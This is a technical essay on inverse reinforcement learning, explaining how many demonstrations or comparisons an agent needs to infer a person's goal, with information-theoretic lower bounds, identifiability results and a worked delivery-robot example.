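# How much a human must demonstrate for an agent to identify their goals

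## Goals, demonstrations and lower bounds

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a person's goal from their behaviour. A learning system (the agent) records a person (the demonstrator) performing a task and searches for a goal that would explain what they did. The approach suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, which involves trading off speed, following distance, lane choice and much else. They could drive but doubted that they could write the trade-off down.

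*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work in control theory on recovering the objective behind optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) brought the problem into artificial intelligence. Their paper, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the goals under which a given behaviour is optimal. Two of its three algorithms assume complete knowledge of how the demonstrator behaves, so they do not address how much demonstration is needed. Abbeel and Ng later asked how many times an expert has to demonstrate a task before an agent can perform it as well, and proved an answer. Theorists have since proved many more, and the figures differ enormously, in large part because the theorems differ in what the agent has to learn and in what they count.

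### The delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels around an office building might have 100 possible situations, most of them places on the floor plan, and 4 moves in each. One run lasts 20 steps. Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the 100 situations), actions (the 4 moves), the probabilities of getting from one state to another after each move, and a reward function, which gives a number for how good each state or action is. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and move, not on how the robot got there. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in a run, here 20. A policy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, in every state.

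The owner's goal is the reward function, which the robot does not know. With no further assumptions, specifying this function could take 400 numbers, one for every pair of state and move. Much of the theory simplifies the problem by assuming that the owner cares about a set of features the robot can observe, here 10, such as whether the parcel has arrived, whether the robot is on the carpet and how close it is to a person. Each feature has a value between 0 and 1, and the reward for a step is a weighted sum of the features. The goal is then a list of 10 weights. Abbeel and Ng also require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward for a step between −1 and 1 and the total for a run between −20 and 20.

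Because the reward is a weighted sum, the total reward of a run is the same weighted sum of the run's feature totals. Two policies with equal average feature totals are therefore equally good for the owner, whatever the weights are. So an agent can match the owner's results without learning the weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works this way, searching for a mixture of policies whose average feature totals come close to the demonstrator's.

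The set of candidates has to contain the truth, an assumption that theorists call realizability. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) assumes that the agent chooses from a set of policies that includes the demonstrator's own. For the robot, the assumption is that the candidate goals include the owner's. This fails if the owner hates noise and no feature records noise. The damage can still be modest. Abbeel and Ng showed that such a failure increases their method's loss by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in the reward of any one state.

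### Kinds of evidence

A demonstration is one recorded run, here 20 pairs of a state and the move the owner made in it. Some theorems assume that the agent sees the owner's whole policy, which is what she would do in each of the 100 states, including those she never reaches. The agent can't learn this exactly from any finite number of runs, but the assumption is useful because anything still unknown under it would also be unknown after unlimited demonstrations of the same task.

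The owner can also answer questions. In the interactive setting that Foster and colleagues describe, the agent acts for itself and the demonstrator gives the action she would have taken in each state the agent reaches. The owner can also make a comparison, in which the robot shows her two runs and she picks the better one.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each of these forms of evidence as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set is explicit and has two members. In a demonstration, it is implicit and consists of every run the person could have performed. For the robot, 4 moves over 20 steps make about 1.1 trillion sequences. Switching a robot off is also a choice, between letting the run continue and cutting it short. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between comparisons and demonstrations in a small grid with a rug, dirt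 and a target. A comparison of two paths that both reach the target rules out goals that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the target. A single demonstration of the best path also rules out goals that favour dirt or disfavour the target. Jeon and colleagues point out that the larger set carries a risk because nobody observes it. For example, an owner may take the long way round because they don't know about the back stairs, not because they prefer the longer route.

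### Choice with errors

People do not always pick the best option. The usual model of this is the logistic rule, also called the Boltzmann or softmax rule, under which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. For two runs A and B with total rewards r(A) and r(B),

P(owner picks A) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))).

With more options, the sum in the denominator runs over all of them. β is the rationality parameter. Suppose run A is worth 12 points and run B 11. At β = 0 the owner picks at random, 50% each. At β = 1 she picks A 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95%. As β goes to infinity she always picks the better run, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward function. β is only meaningful relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged.

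*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the logistic rule from two conditions on choice: better actions get higher probability, and the relative preference between two actions depends only on the difference in their values, not on what other actions are available. With three or more actions, only the exponential form satisfies both conditions. With two, there are no other actions to exclude, so any increasing function of the difference would work. The second condition also fails for near-duplicates. An owner who likes two routes equally takes each half the time. If the left and right lanes of one route are counted as separate routes, the rule gives each of the three options a third, so the probability of the other route drops from 50% to 33%, though nothing the owner cares about has changed. Theorems that assume the logistic rule have the same weakness wherever actions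 overlap.

### What the agent is supposed to learn

The least demanding aim is to do as well as the demonstrator in the same task. The agent's shortfall is the demonstrator's expected total reward minus its own. Predicting the demonstrator's behaviour is harder. If two routes are equally good and a robot's owner takes the left one 70% of the time, a robot that always goes left has a shortfall of zero but predicts her badly. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study questions with many correct answers, such as mathematics problems whose solutions can be worded in millions of ways. They show that when the agent knows only that the true reward function belongs to a finite set of candidates, it can learn to answer nearly as well as the demonstrator from a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Under the same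 assumption, it is impossible for the agent to learn to reproduce the demonstrator's distribution of answers.

The most demanding of the three aims is to recover the reward function well enough to act in new tasks. Even perfect prediction in one building may not be enough, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour there. Suppose two owners agree on everything except whether the robot should wait or go round when a trolley blocks the corridor to the lift, which happens in one run out of 100. A robot that mistakes one owner's preference for the other's loses, say, 5 points in a run with a trolley. That averages 0.05 points per run, which hardly anyone would notice. In a building where a trolley always stands in the way, the same robot would lose 5 points on every run.

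Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well learning from demonstrations carries over to new environments, using random decision processes with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations and recorded its largest shortfall over 1,000 environments it had not seen, on a scale that includes a small bonus for random behaviour. When all 100 demonstrations came from a single environment, behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded moves by supervised learning, had a shortfall of 0.15, and learning a reward function did slightly worse, at 0.18. When the demonstrations were spread evenly over ten environments that differed strongly from one another, the shortfall for reward learning fell to 0.03. Whether an inferred reward function carries over to new environments therefore depends on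 where the person demonstrated.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) pose a problem that requires transfer between tasks. The agent acts for a person in one task after another and receives a demonstration each time its behaviour surprises that person. The aim is to keep the number of surprises small.

### What a theorem counts

"Sample complexity" is the number of observations an agent needs, but theorems with similar formulas can count different kinds of observation. Some count demonstrations, and others count human answers, meaning comparisons or actions given on request. Still others count samples of the environment, where the robot tries a move and notes where it ends up, which may take none of the owner's time. Abbeel and Ng said explicitly that they wanted to know how many times an expert must demonstrate, and that their agent did not use the demonstrations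 to learn how the environment works. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) state their main result, which counts environment samples rather than demonstrations, for the case where the demonstrator's policy is already known.

How human effort is counted can change which method is better. According to *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), no method improves on behaviour cloning in general when effort is counted by the run, but asking for actions while the agent practises can beat it when effort is counted by the state. For example, the robot may be unsure about only one of the 20 states in a run. If effort is counted by the state, it can ask the owner about that one alone, and her answer counts as one state instead of a full run of 20.

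### Upper and lower bounds

No finite amount of evidence gives certainty, so the theorems use two tolerances. The accuracy ε (epsilon) is the largest acceptable error, such as a shortfall of 2 points per run. The confidence level δ (delta) is the acceptable chance of missing that target because of unlucky data. An upper bound is a proof that a particular method meets both tolerances with a given number of observations.

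Abbeel and Ng's theorem is an upper bound on demonstrations. They work with a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, but the argument carries over to runs of fixed length. The agent averages each of the k feature totals over m demonstrations. A standard inequality for averages (Hoeffding's) limits the chance that any one average is far off, and adding up the k chances covers all the features at once. If every average is close, the agent can match the demonstrator for every possible list of weights. It follows that

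m = (2k·H²/ε²) · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough. For the robot, with k = 10, H = 20, ε = 2 and δ = 0.05, that is about 12,000 runs. The 100 states and 4 moves do not enter, because the features have already compressed them.

A lower bound on the number of demonstrations must hold for every method, including ones nobody has invented, so only a lower bound can rule out a cleverer method that needs just ten. In the example of the two owners and the trolley, the patient and impatient owners' records are identical if none of the n demonstrations includes a trolley. Any method will then be wrong about at least one of the owners at least half the time. The chance of seeing no trolley in n demonstrations is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of error for at least one owner is at least half that. Reducing that chance to 5% takes at least 230 demonstrations.

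A minimax lower bound concerns how well the best method can do on the goal that is worst for it. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe the general recipe. One picks a set of possible truths that are hard to tell apart but different enough that confusing them matters, then shows that no method can reliably tell from the data which one is true. This second step often uses Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of error to the information in the data. Choosing the set is, in their words, "somewhat of an art". A proof that one particular algorithm does badly is weaker. Foster and colleagues point out that an older result of this kind, on behaviour cloning, left open whether another method could do better from the same recorded runs.

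When an upper and a lower bound agree, as those of Metelli and colleagues do up to logarithmic factors, they settle the worst case, but the typical case may be very different. The 230 runs are for owners who differ only over a rare event. An owner whose preference shows in every run may reveal it in the first, and if nearly all owners are patient, a robot that assumes patience will usually be right with no demonstrations. Scarlett and Cevher call averaging over likely truths in this way the Bayesian setting, and minimax bounds deliberately leave such averages out.

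Upper bounds can be just as far from practice. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features. For an average error of 0.1 per step at 95% confidence, their formula requires roughly 100,000 demonstrations, yet in the experiment "only a few" brought the agent close to the expert's performance. In a driving simulator, the algorithm learned each of five driving styles from a single two-minute run. There was no true reward to score against, so they could judge the results only by how the driving looked and by the feature totals. The formula has to cover demonstrators whose feature totals swing from one extreme to the other between runs, and the totals in these experiments evidently did not vary that much. Metelli and colleagues list bounds that adapt to the difficulty of the particular problem among the field's open questions.

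## How much information a demonstration can carry

The robot can't learn more about its owner's goal from a demonstration than the demonstration contains. Information theory measures this content in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each bit can halve the number of candidate goals, so identifying one of M equally likely goals takes log₂ M bits. No method can do this with fewer demonstrations than log₂ M divided by the most bits one demonstration can carry.

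### The counting bound

Suppose the owner demonstrates N runs of H steps, with A possible actions at each step. The recording alternates between her actions and the states they led to. The information it contains about her goal is the sum of what each entry adds beyond the entries before it.

If the robot already knows the dynamics (the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another) and these don't depend on the person's goal, only the person's actions are evidence about that goal. For example, a door that sticks one time in ten does so whether or not its owner hates noise. Once the robot has seen her push the door, whether it opens is no evidence about what she wants. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) rely on this in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they estimate how much a demonstration would reveal about a reward function. The probabilities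 of the starting state and the transitions cancel out of their formula, leaving only the probabilities of the actions.

A choice among A options carries at most log₂ A bits. A run has H such choices, so for N runs

information about the goal ≤ N · H · log₂ A.

The result changes if the agent must also learn the dynamics. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a family of problems with n states and two actions in which the first action is always the best one, so the demonstrator behaves identically in all of them and her choices carry no information. The problems differ only in where the second action leads, and a reward function that explains her behaviour in one problem fails in every other. The agent must identify which problem it is in from observed transitions, and the number of transitions it needs grows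 at least in proportion to n log n. This is a bound on samples of the environment, unlike the counting bound above, which concerns the person's choices.

### From bits to a minimum number of runs

Fano's inequality turns a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Let P be the chance that the agent's guess about the goal is wrong. After the agent has guessed, someone who wanted to know the true goal could first ask whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, they would still have to find the true goal among the others, which takes at most log₂ M bits, but this happens only a fraction P of the time. The uncertainty left after the guess is therefore at most 1 + P·log₂ M. It is also at least log₂ M minus the information in the data, because a guess can't contain more about the goal than the data behind it. Putting the two together gives

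P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

Here log₂ M is the uncertainty at the start, I is the information that the data carry about the goal, and the 1 is the cost of asking whether the guess was right. With the counting bound in place of I, an error rate of at most δ requires

N ≥ ((1 − δ) · log₂ M − 1) / (H · log₂ A).

The short form is useless when there are only two candidates, because its right-hand side is never positive. For that case, Scarlett and Cevher recommend the longer form, which keeps the exact uncertainty about whether the guess is right instead of rounding it up to 1 bit.

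Real weights vary continuously, and no finite number of bits fixes a real number exactly. Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, replace the number of candidates with a ratio of volumes: the volume of all possible answers divided by the volume of those close enough to count as correct. Suppose each of d weights can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 (a looser condition than Abbeel and Ng's, which limits their sum) and the agent must get every weight right to within ε. The possible answers fill a cube of volume 2ᵈ, and the acceptable ones fill at most (2ε)ᵈ. The ratio is (1/ε)ᵈ, so log₂ M becomes d·log₂(1/ε):

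N ≥ ((1 − δ) · d · log₂(1/ε) − 1) / (H · log₂ A).

Halving the permitted error adds only one bit per weight. For ten weights and ε = 1/16, the total is 40 bits.

### One run or forty comparisons

If each of the robot's ten weights can take 16 levels, there are 16¹⁰ possible goals, or about 1.1 trillion, and identifying one takes the same 40 bits. A run of 20 moves with 4 options each also carries at most 20 × 2 = 40 bits, so counting bits alone doesn't rule out the robot identifying the goal from a single run. That would require every sequence of 20 moves to be the best one for exactly one list of weights. No real building meets this condition, if only because many of the sequences lead into a wall.

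A comparison has two possible answers and so gives at most 1 bit, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes. The robot needs at least 40 comparisons. After n answers there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of yes and no, and the robot makes one guess for each pattern, so with 39 answers it can be right about at most half of the goals. Fano's inequality gives a slightly weaker minimum of 37 comparisons for a 5% error rate, but it also accounts for observations that are partly predictable, while counting patterns ignores that predictability.

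When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Jeon and colleagues describe a comparison between two runs as a flat cut through the space of possible weights that rules out all the weights on one side. A demonstration by someone who always chooses the best run makes one such cut for every run she could have chosen instead, although many of the cuts are redundant.

Comparisons are slower than demonstrations but can narrow down a person's goals further. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full set of comparisons leaves fewer possible reward functions than the full set of optimal demonstrations. A demonstration shows only that a run is at least as good as others from the same starting state, whereas a comparison can rank any two runs. For example, the robot can ask whether a short trip from the post room is better than a long one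 from the loading bay, which no demonstration can show. Demonstrations can also mislead about what the person wants from a machine. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites evidence from 2017 that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they themselves drive.

The figure of 40 bits per run assumes that all four moves are equally likely at every step, whatever has happened before. In practice, most moves are easy to predict. Suppose an observer who knows the building but not the owner's weights gives her actual next move a 95% chance at each step, and the other three moves share the remaining 5%. The average information in a move, called its entropy, is then

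0.95 · log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 · log₂(3/0.05) ≈ 0.37 bits

instead of 2. A 20-step run carries about 7.3 bits, and the robot needs at least 6 runs.

### Why real requirements are higher

Even 7.3 bits is a maximum. An owner who follows a fixed rule makes the same move every time she is in the same state, so the robot learns nothing new when she returns to one. A 20-step run through 12 different states therefore carries at most 24 bits. If she starts again from the same place and the building behaves as before, the second run repeats the first and adds no information. Unlimited demonstrations from such an owner in this building could give at most 200 bits, 2 for each of the 100 states.

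Many moves would also be the same under every candidate goal. In a corridor with the lift at the far end, owners who care about carpets and owners who care about noise all walk forward. If 15 of the 20 moves are like this, the other 5 carry at most 10 bits, even if they are completely unpredictable, so the robot needs at least 4 runs.

Goals can also be hard to tell apart. Two owners whose weights differ slightly will usually take the same route, so the robot can distinguish them only in a situation where the difference leads them to choose differently. The robot cannot distinguish some goals however many demonstrations it sees. For example, doubling all ten weights leaves the best route unchanged.

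A move can be hard to predict and still carry no information about the demonstrator's goal. Bajgar and colleagues' test environment, a 6-by-6 grid, includes a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. All five actions there have the same result, so a demonstrator who follows the logistic rule picks among them at random. Her moves have the highest possible entropy, 2.3 bits each, but reveal nothing about her goal. They also tested an earlier method, by Kweon and colleagues (2023), that requests demonstrations from wherever the moves are hardest to predict. It requested only demonstrations that started in jail, so it learned nothing. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, in general, entropy stays high wherever several actions are equally good, even if the agent already knows everything about that state.

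A few cells elsewhere in the same grid held nearly all of the information. In both this environment and a second, random one, the agent learned more from asking for a whole run than from asking for a single action. But it learned at least as much as from the run, and often more, by asking for as many single actions as the run had steps, each in a well-chosen state. The steps of a run tend to be less useful than the same number of separate questions because the agent can't choose which states the run passes through.

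Comparisons can fall short of their 1 bit in a similar way. If two runs differ in something the owner can't see on the screen, her answer is a guess. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are nearly equal in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both can produce answers split evenly between the options, and the answers alone don't show which case it is. Xing also proves a version of Fano's bound that holds when the agent chooses each question based on earlier answers. The bound depends on the total information in the answers rather than their number, so carefully chosen questions don't help if the person still can't see the difference.

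Counting the candidate goals underestimates the number of demonstrations most severely when the situations that distinguish those goals are rare. Suppose the owner's goal consists of 40 yes-or-no preferences, each about a different obstruction, such as a trolley, a wet floor or a closed fire door. In 5% of runs the robot meets one of the 40 obstructions, and the other 95% look the same for every owner. An average run then carries at most 0.05 bits. Identifying the goal with a 5% error rate takes at least 37 bits, so the robot needs at least 37/0.05 = 740 runs, even though the number of candidate goals hasn't changed.

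Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove a general result of this form for tasks in which the demonstrator gives one response to each input. With M candidate reward functions, some problems require on the order of (log M)/ε demonstrations for the agent to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance, even when the demonstrator always gives a best response. The counting bound, which is based only on how much a demonstration could contain, has no factor of 1/ε. The factor appears here even though the agent only has to perform about as well as the demonstrator, not identify the goal.

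### What prior knowledge buys

Everything so far treats the candidate goals as equally likely. A robot that has worked for other people may know better. The uncertainty at the start is then the entropy of its prior, meaning the probabilities it gives the goals before it has seen any demonstration. Duchi and Wainwright derive a form of the inequality that makes no assumption about these probabilities. For exact identification, the data must supply at least

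prior entropy − 1 − δ · log₂ M

bits. With equally likely goals, this is the earlier condition.

Suppose 90% of owners have the usual value for any given weight, the rest are spread evenly over the other 15 levels, and the ten weights are independent. The entropy is then 0.86 bits per weight, or 8.6 bits in total instead of 40. For an error rate of 5%, the minimum number of comparisons falls from 37 to 6. It is harder to calculate how many fewer demonstrations are needed, because the same prior makes the owner's moves easier to predict, so each run carries less information.

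These figures are averages over owners, and the prior makes an unusual owner's goal harder to identify. The goal of an owner who is unusual in all ten weights has a prior probability of 1 in 150¹⁰, or about 2⁻⁷². To become nearly certain of it, the robot needs 72 bits of evidence, compared with 40 without the prior. If the prior gives her goal zero probability, the robot can't identify it from any amount of evidence.

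### Inferring intent from one to three demonstrations

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, tested how much a rich prior can help. Their system represents a goal as a short computer program, such as "place the large boxes on the shelf, then the small boxes". A vision-language model, which is trained on images as well as text, takes the demonstration as input and proposes candidate programs. It supplies the prior, since it tends to propose things that people plausibly want, and its instructions favour short, general programs. A planner then calculates how efficient the demonstrated behaviour was compared with other ways of carrying out each program, and the system gives more weight to programs under which the demonstrator acted efficiently. The model uses these scores to revise its proposals, and the process repeats until the system picks the most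 probable program.

The researchers built 35 simulated tasks that involve moving coloured shapes around a table. In one, a demonstrator pushes a green circle aside and moves a purple one to the top right corner. The intended goal was to move the object whose colour didn't match, and the green circle was moved only because it was in the way. But "move the purple objects to the top right" fits the recording just as well. The researchers tested each inferred program on three new sets of objects, with five random arrangements of each set. They compared the system with the same kind of model working without the planner's scores.

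| Tasks | Demonstrations | Success with planner's scores | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 spatial tasks | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| 25 spatial tasks | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| 10 tasks with added logic | 3 | 24% | 14% |

In one task from the last group, the circles belong in the top right when the scene contains a triangle, and the boxes belong there when it doesn't. A single demonstration, however detailed, shows only one branch of that rule, and the researchers designed these tasks to need three demonstrations. They also asked 24 people to watch the same videos and describe the goals, and kept 23 people's answers. The system identified the intended goal more often after three demonstrations than people did after one.

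On a real robot arm, the system inferred the right program for three of four sorting and tidying tasks from one demonstration. Two more demonstrations didn't raise that number, but the inferred programs then produced the right result in new scenes 57% of the time, up from 42%. Without the planner's scores, they did so 10% of the time after three demonstrations. Four tasks are too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

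These results are consistent with the counting bound. A demonstration of 80 to 120 video frames, each with a recorded position and grip, can carry far more bits than such a goal requires, and the prior had already made most conceivable goals very unlikely. The experiment shows that one to three demonstrations can be enough for some everyday tasks if the prior suits them. It does not measure the minimum needed, because Zandonati and colleagues didn't measure the entropy of the prior, and counting demonstrations leaves out the human data used to train the model. Success in the tests also overstates how often the system identified the goal, because a program that always uses the top right corner passes even when the demonstrator meant that either top corner would do.

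To save computation, the method gives zero probability to any goal that the demonstrator never achieved. So if someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down elsewhere, the system cannot conclude that they wanted it on the coaster.

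## Which goals demonstrations can tell apart

Counting bits gives a minimum number of demonstrations for goals that demonstrations can distinguish, but no number is enough for other goals. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would single it out. To test this, theorists suppose the agent knows the demonstrator's whole policy and ask what it still can't work out about the reward function. The answer depends on whether the agent will act in the same task or in new ones, and on what it may assume about how the person turns goals into behaviour.

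### The feasible reward set

Suppose the owner always chooses the best action and the reward for a step depends only on the state she is in. A discount factor γ (gamma) makes each step count γ times as much as the one before. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted total she collects from there on, so it equals the reward R(s) plus γ times the average value of the next state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out when her policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition from the fact that every action in a state earns the same immediate reward, so only the next states matter. Her action must lead to next states with an average value at least as high as any other action would give. In matrix form,

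(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P* contains the transition probabilities under the owner's actions, Pₐ contains those under action a, I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the list of values. The feasible reward set consists of all reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal.

Take a building with three rooms in a row: a post room, a corridor and an office. In each room the owner can wait or go forward, and in the office going forward has no effect. She always goes forward until she reaches the office. With γ = 0.9, the condition reduces to two inequalities:

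R(office) ≥ R(corridor)

0.1·R(corridor) + 0.9·R(office) ≥ R(post room)

Very different owners satisfy both.

| Owner | Post room | Corridor | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dislikes the post room | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dislikes the corridor most | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Cares about nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The all-zero reward function belongs to every feasible set, because it makes every policy optimal. The inequalities exclude some other goals. For example, an owner who dislikes only the corridor, with rewards of 0, −1 and 0, would never leave the post room. But if each room's reward is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, 32% of reward functions remain. Unlimited demonstrations therefore give the robot roughly 1.7 bits of information about the owner's goal, close to the maximum of 2 bits for a building with two real choices.

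If the office is now locked, the owner who dislikes the post room will wait in the corridor, while the owner who dislikes the corridor most will stay in the post room. A robot that has mistaken one for the other will do the opposite of what its owner wants.

Metelli and colleagues use an explicit recipe for the feasible set in tasks of fixed length. Each state can have any value at each step, and each action the demonstrator never takes can have any penalty of zero or more. The reward for an action is the value of the current state, minus the average value of the next state, minus any penalty. Apart from a limit on the size of rewards, every choice of values and penalties gives a feasible reward function, and every feasible reward function can be produced this way. The feasible set depends only on which actions the demonstrator ever takes, not on how often she takes them.

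This ambiguity does not always matter. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose that data are sufficient for a use if all the reward functions that fit them give the same result in that use. If the agent will act in the same building, demonstrations are sufficient when the owner takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Since she never waits, waiting must then be worse, which rules out the all-zero reward function, and all the remaining candidates have the same optimal policies.

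### Ambiguities that are harmless in new tasks

Amin and colleagues study an agent that serves one person across a series of tasks. The tasks can differ in their dynamics and in a known task reward, which the person adds to her own. Two reward functions for the person are behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every task. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and colleagues prove that two functions are equivalent if and only if they differ by a constant. An agent that knows the person's reward function up to an added constant can therefore act optimally for her in any task.

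Adding a constant to the reward at each step raises every policy's total equally if all runs last equally long. But if a run ends when the parcel arrives, an extra point per step would reward the robot for delivering slowly.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged when the person's own reward is the only one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this kind of ambiguity as superficial and call it "representational". The later proposition doesn't allow rescaling because the added task rewards can reveal the scale of the person's preferences. Suppose a delivery earns a known 3 points and the only route disturbs a meeting. An owner who loses 2 points by disturbing people would still deliver the parcel, but one who loses 4 would not.

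Rewards that depend on both the current and the next state allow another harmless change, called potential shaping. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a run the added terms cancel, except for an amount that depends only on where the run started. For example, if γ = 0.9 and Φ is 10 for the office and 0 elsewhere, an owner who earns 1 point for every step she spends in the office is equivalent to one who gets 9 points on entering it and loses 9 on leaving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, and that any other added reward can change them in some environment. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), shaping remains the only safe addition even when the agent has certain kinds of knowledge about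 the dynamics. Amin and colleagues' proposition doesn't include shaping because, unless Φ is the same everywhere, it turns a reward that depends only on the current state into one that also depends on the next.

Shaping is safe only if it covers every possible move. The office in the three-room building has no exit, so the agent might learn the 9 points for entering but not the loss for leaving. In a building where the office has an exit, that agent would walk in and out repeatedly to collect the 9 points.

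### Ambiguities that matter in new tasks

Missing information of this kind is the most obvious danger in a new environment. An owner who always takes the best route reveals little about the rooms off it. They can't be attractive enough to justify a detour, but Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards inside them are otherwise almost unconstrained. An owner who makes random errors eventually visits every state she can reach, so with unlimited demonstrations this information is missing only for states she can't reach.

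Chance outcomes create a further ambiguity when the reward depends on what happens after an action. Suppose a door sticks one time in ten. An owner who earns 1 point if it opens and nothing if it sticks gets 0.9 points on average from pushing it. An owner who earns 2 points if it opens and loses 9 if it sticks gets the same average. The two behave identically here, but in a building where doors stick half the time, pushing is worth an average of 0.5 points to the first and −3.5 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's transition probabilities differ in a new environment, then for any average reward, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the action that average in the new environment. The theorem requires that rewards can vary with the outcome. If they depend only on the state and action, the ambiguity about the door disappears.

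An agent that can't get more evidence still has to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into three groups: some use an arbitrary feasible reward function, some minimise the worst shortfall over the feasible set, and some minimise the average shortfall. Averaging requires a prior, and they show that the usual one, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others. In the three-room building, before anyone has observed the owner, this prior gives a 33% probability to the policy of leaving the post room and waiting in the corridor, but 17% to the policy of waiting in whichever of those two rooms she is in. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that make all policies equally likely, and plan with the average of a bounded part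 of the feasible set. This removes one arbitrary preference, but the result is still a guess about the owner's goals.

### How noise and variety restore identification

The demonstrator's errors can help if the agent knows how she makes them. Under the logistic rule, the frequency with which she waits shows how strongly she prefers going forward. An owner with the all-zero reward function would choose at random, so an owner who nearly always goes forward can't have it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a demonstrator who maximises her total reward plus λ times the entropy of her choices. This gives a logistic rule that takes future rewards into account, with rationality parameter β = 1/λ. They assume that the agent knows λ and the demonstrator's policy π. Their first theorem is that for any choice of values v(s), exactly one reward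 function explains the policy:

R(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·(average of v over the next states).

The delivery robot's reward function has 400 entries, one for each of four actions in each of 100 states. The demonstrator's policy supplies 300 independent numbers, three per state, because the four action probabilities in a state add up to 1. The other 100 numbers needed to determine the reward function are the free values, one per state.

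Because the values are free, the agent can't separate immediate rewards from future ones. The owner who enjoys every step in the office and the owner who wants the 9 points for entering go forward equally often, even if they make errors. To tell them apart, the agent can watch them act under a different discount factor. At γ = 0.5, entering the office is worth only 1 point to the owner who enjoys being there but still 9 to the one who wants the bonus. One way to change the discount factor would be to cancel runs at random. For someone who otherwise treats all steps alike, a 10% chance of cancellation at each step works like γ = 0.9, and a 50% chance like γ = 0.5.

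Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward function, under different discount factors or different dynamics, determine that function up to a constant if the two tasks are "value-distinguishing". Two tasks are value-distinguishing if no change of values in one has the same effect on rewards as a change of values in the other, unless at least one of the changes is the same in every state. For the robot, this condition gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, so it usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. It fails if the owner's moves make no difference to where she ends up. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such failures in terms of shaping. The reward function remains ambiguous if shaping it one way in one environment and another way in the other produces the same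 new function. Cao and colleagues also point out that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward if the equations are close to degenerate.

A demonstrator who always acts optimally can also reveal her reward function, up to an additive constant and a scale factor, if the agent sees her act in enough suitably chosen environments. Amin and Singh show that if the agent can choose any environment, the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

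A single environment can be enough if runs have a fixed length, the reward is the same at every step, and the agent knows what each final state is worth. The owner's last choice then depends only on its immediate reward and a known final value, while her earlier choices also depend on what comes later. Cao and colleagues show that in a building where nothing happens by chance, runs of d + 1 steps identify the reward up to a constant if the owner can wait at the starting point and reach every state from there within d moves. The agent must know her choice probabilities at every step, and estimating them takes many runs.

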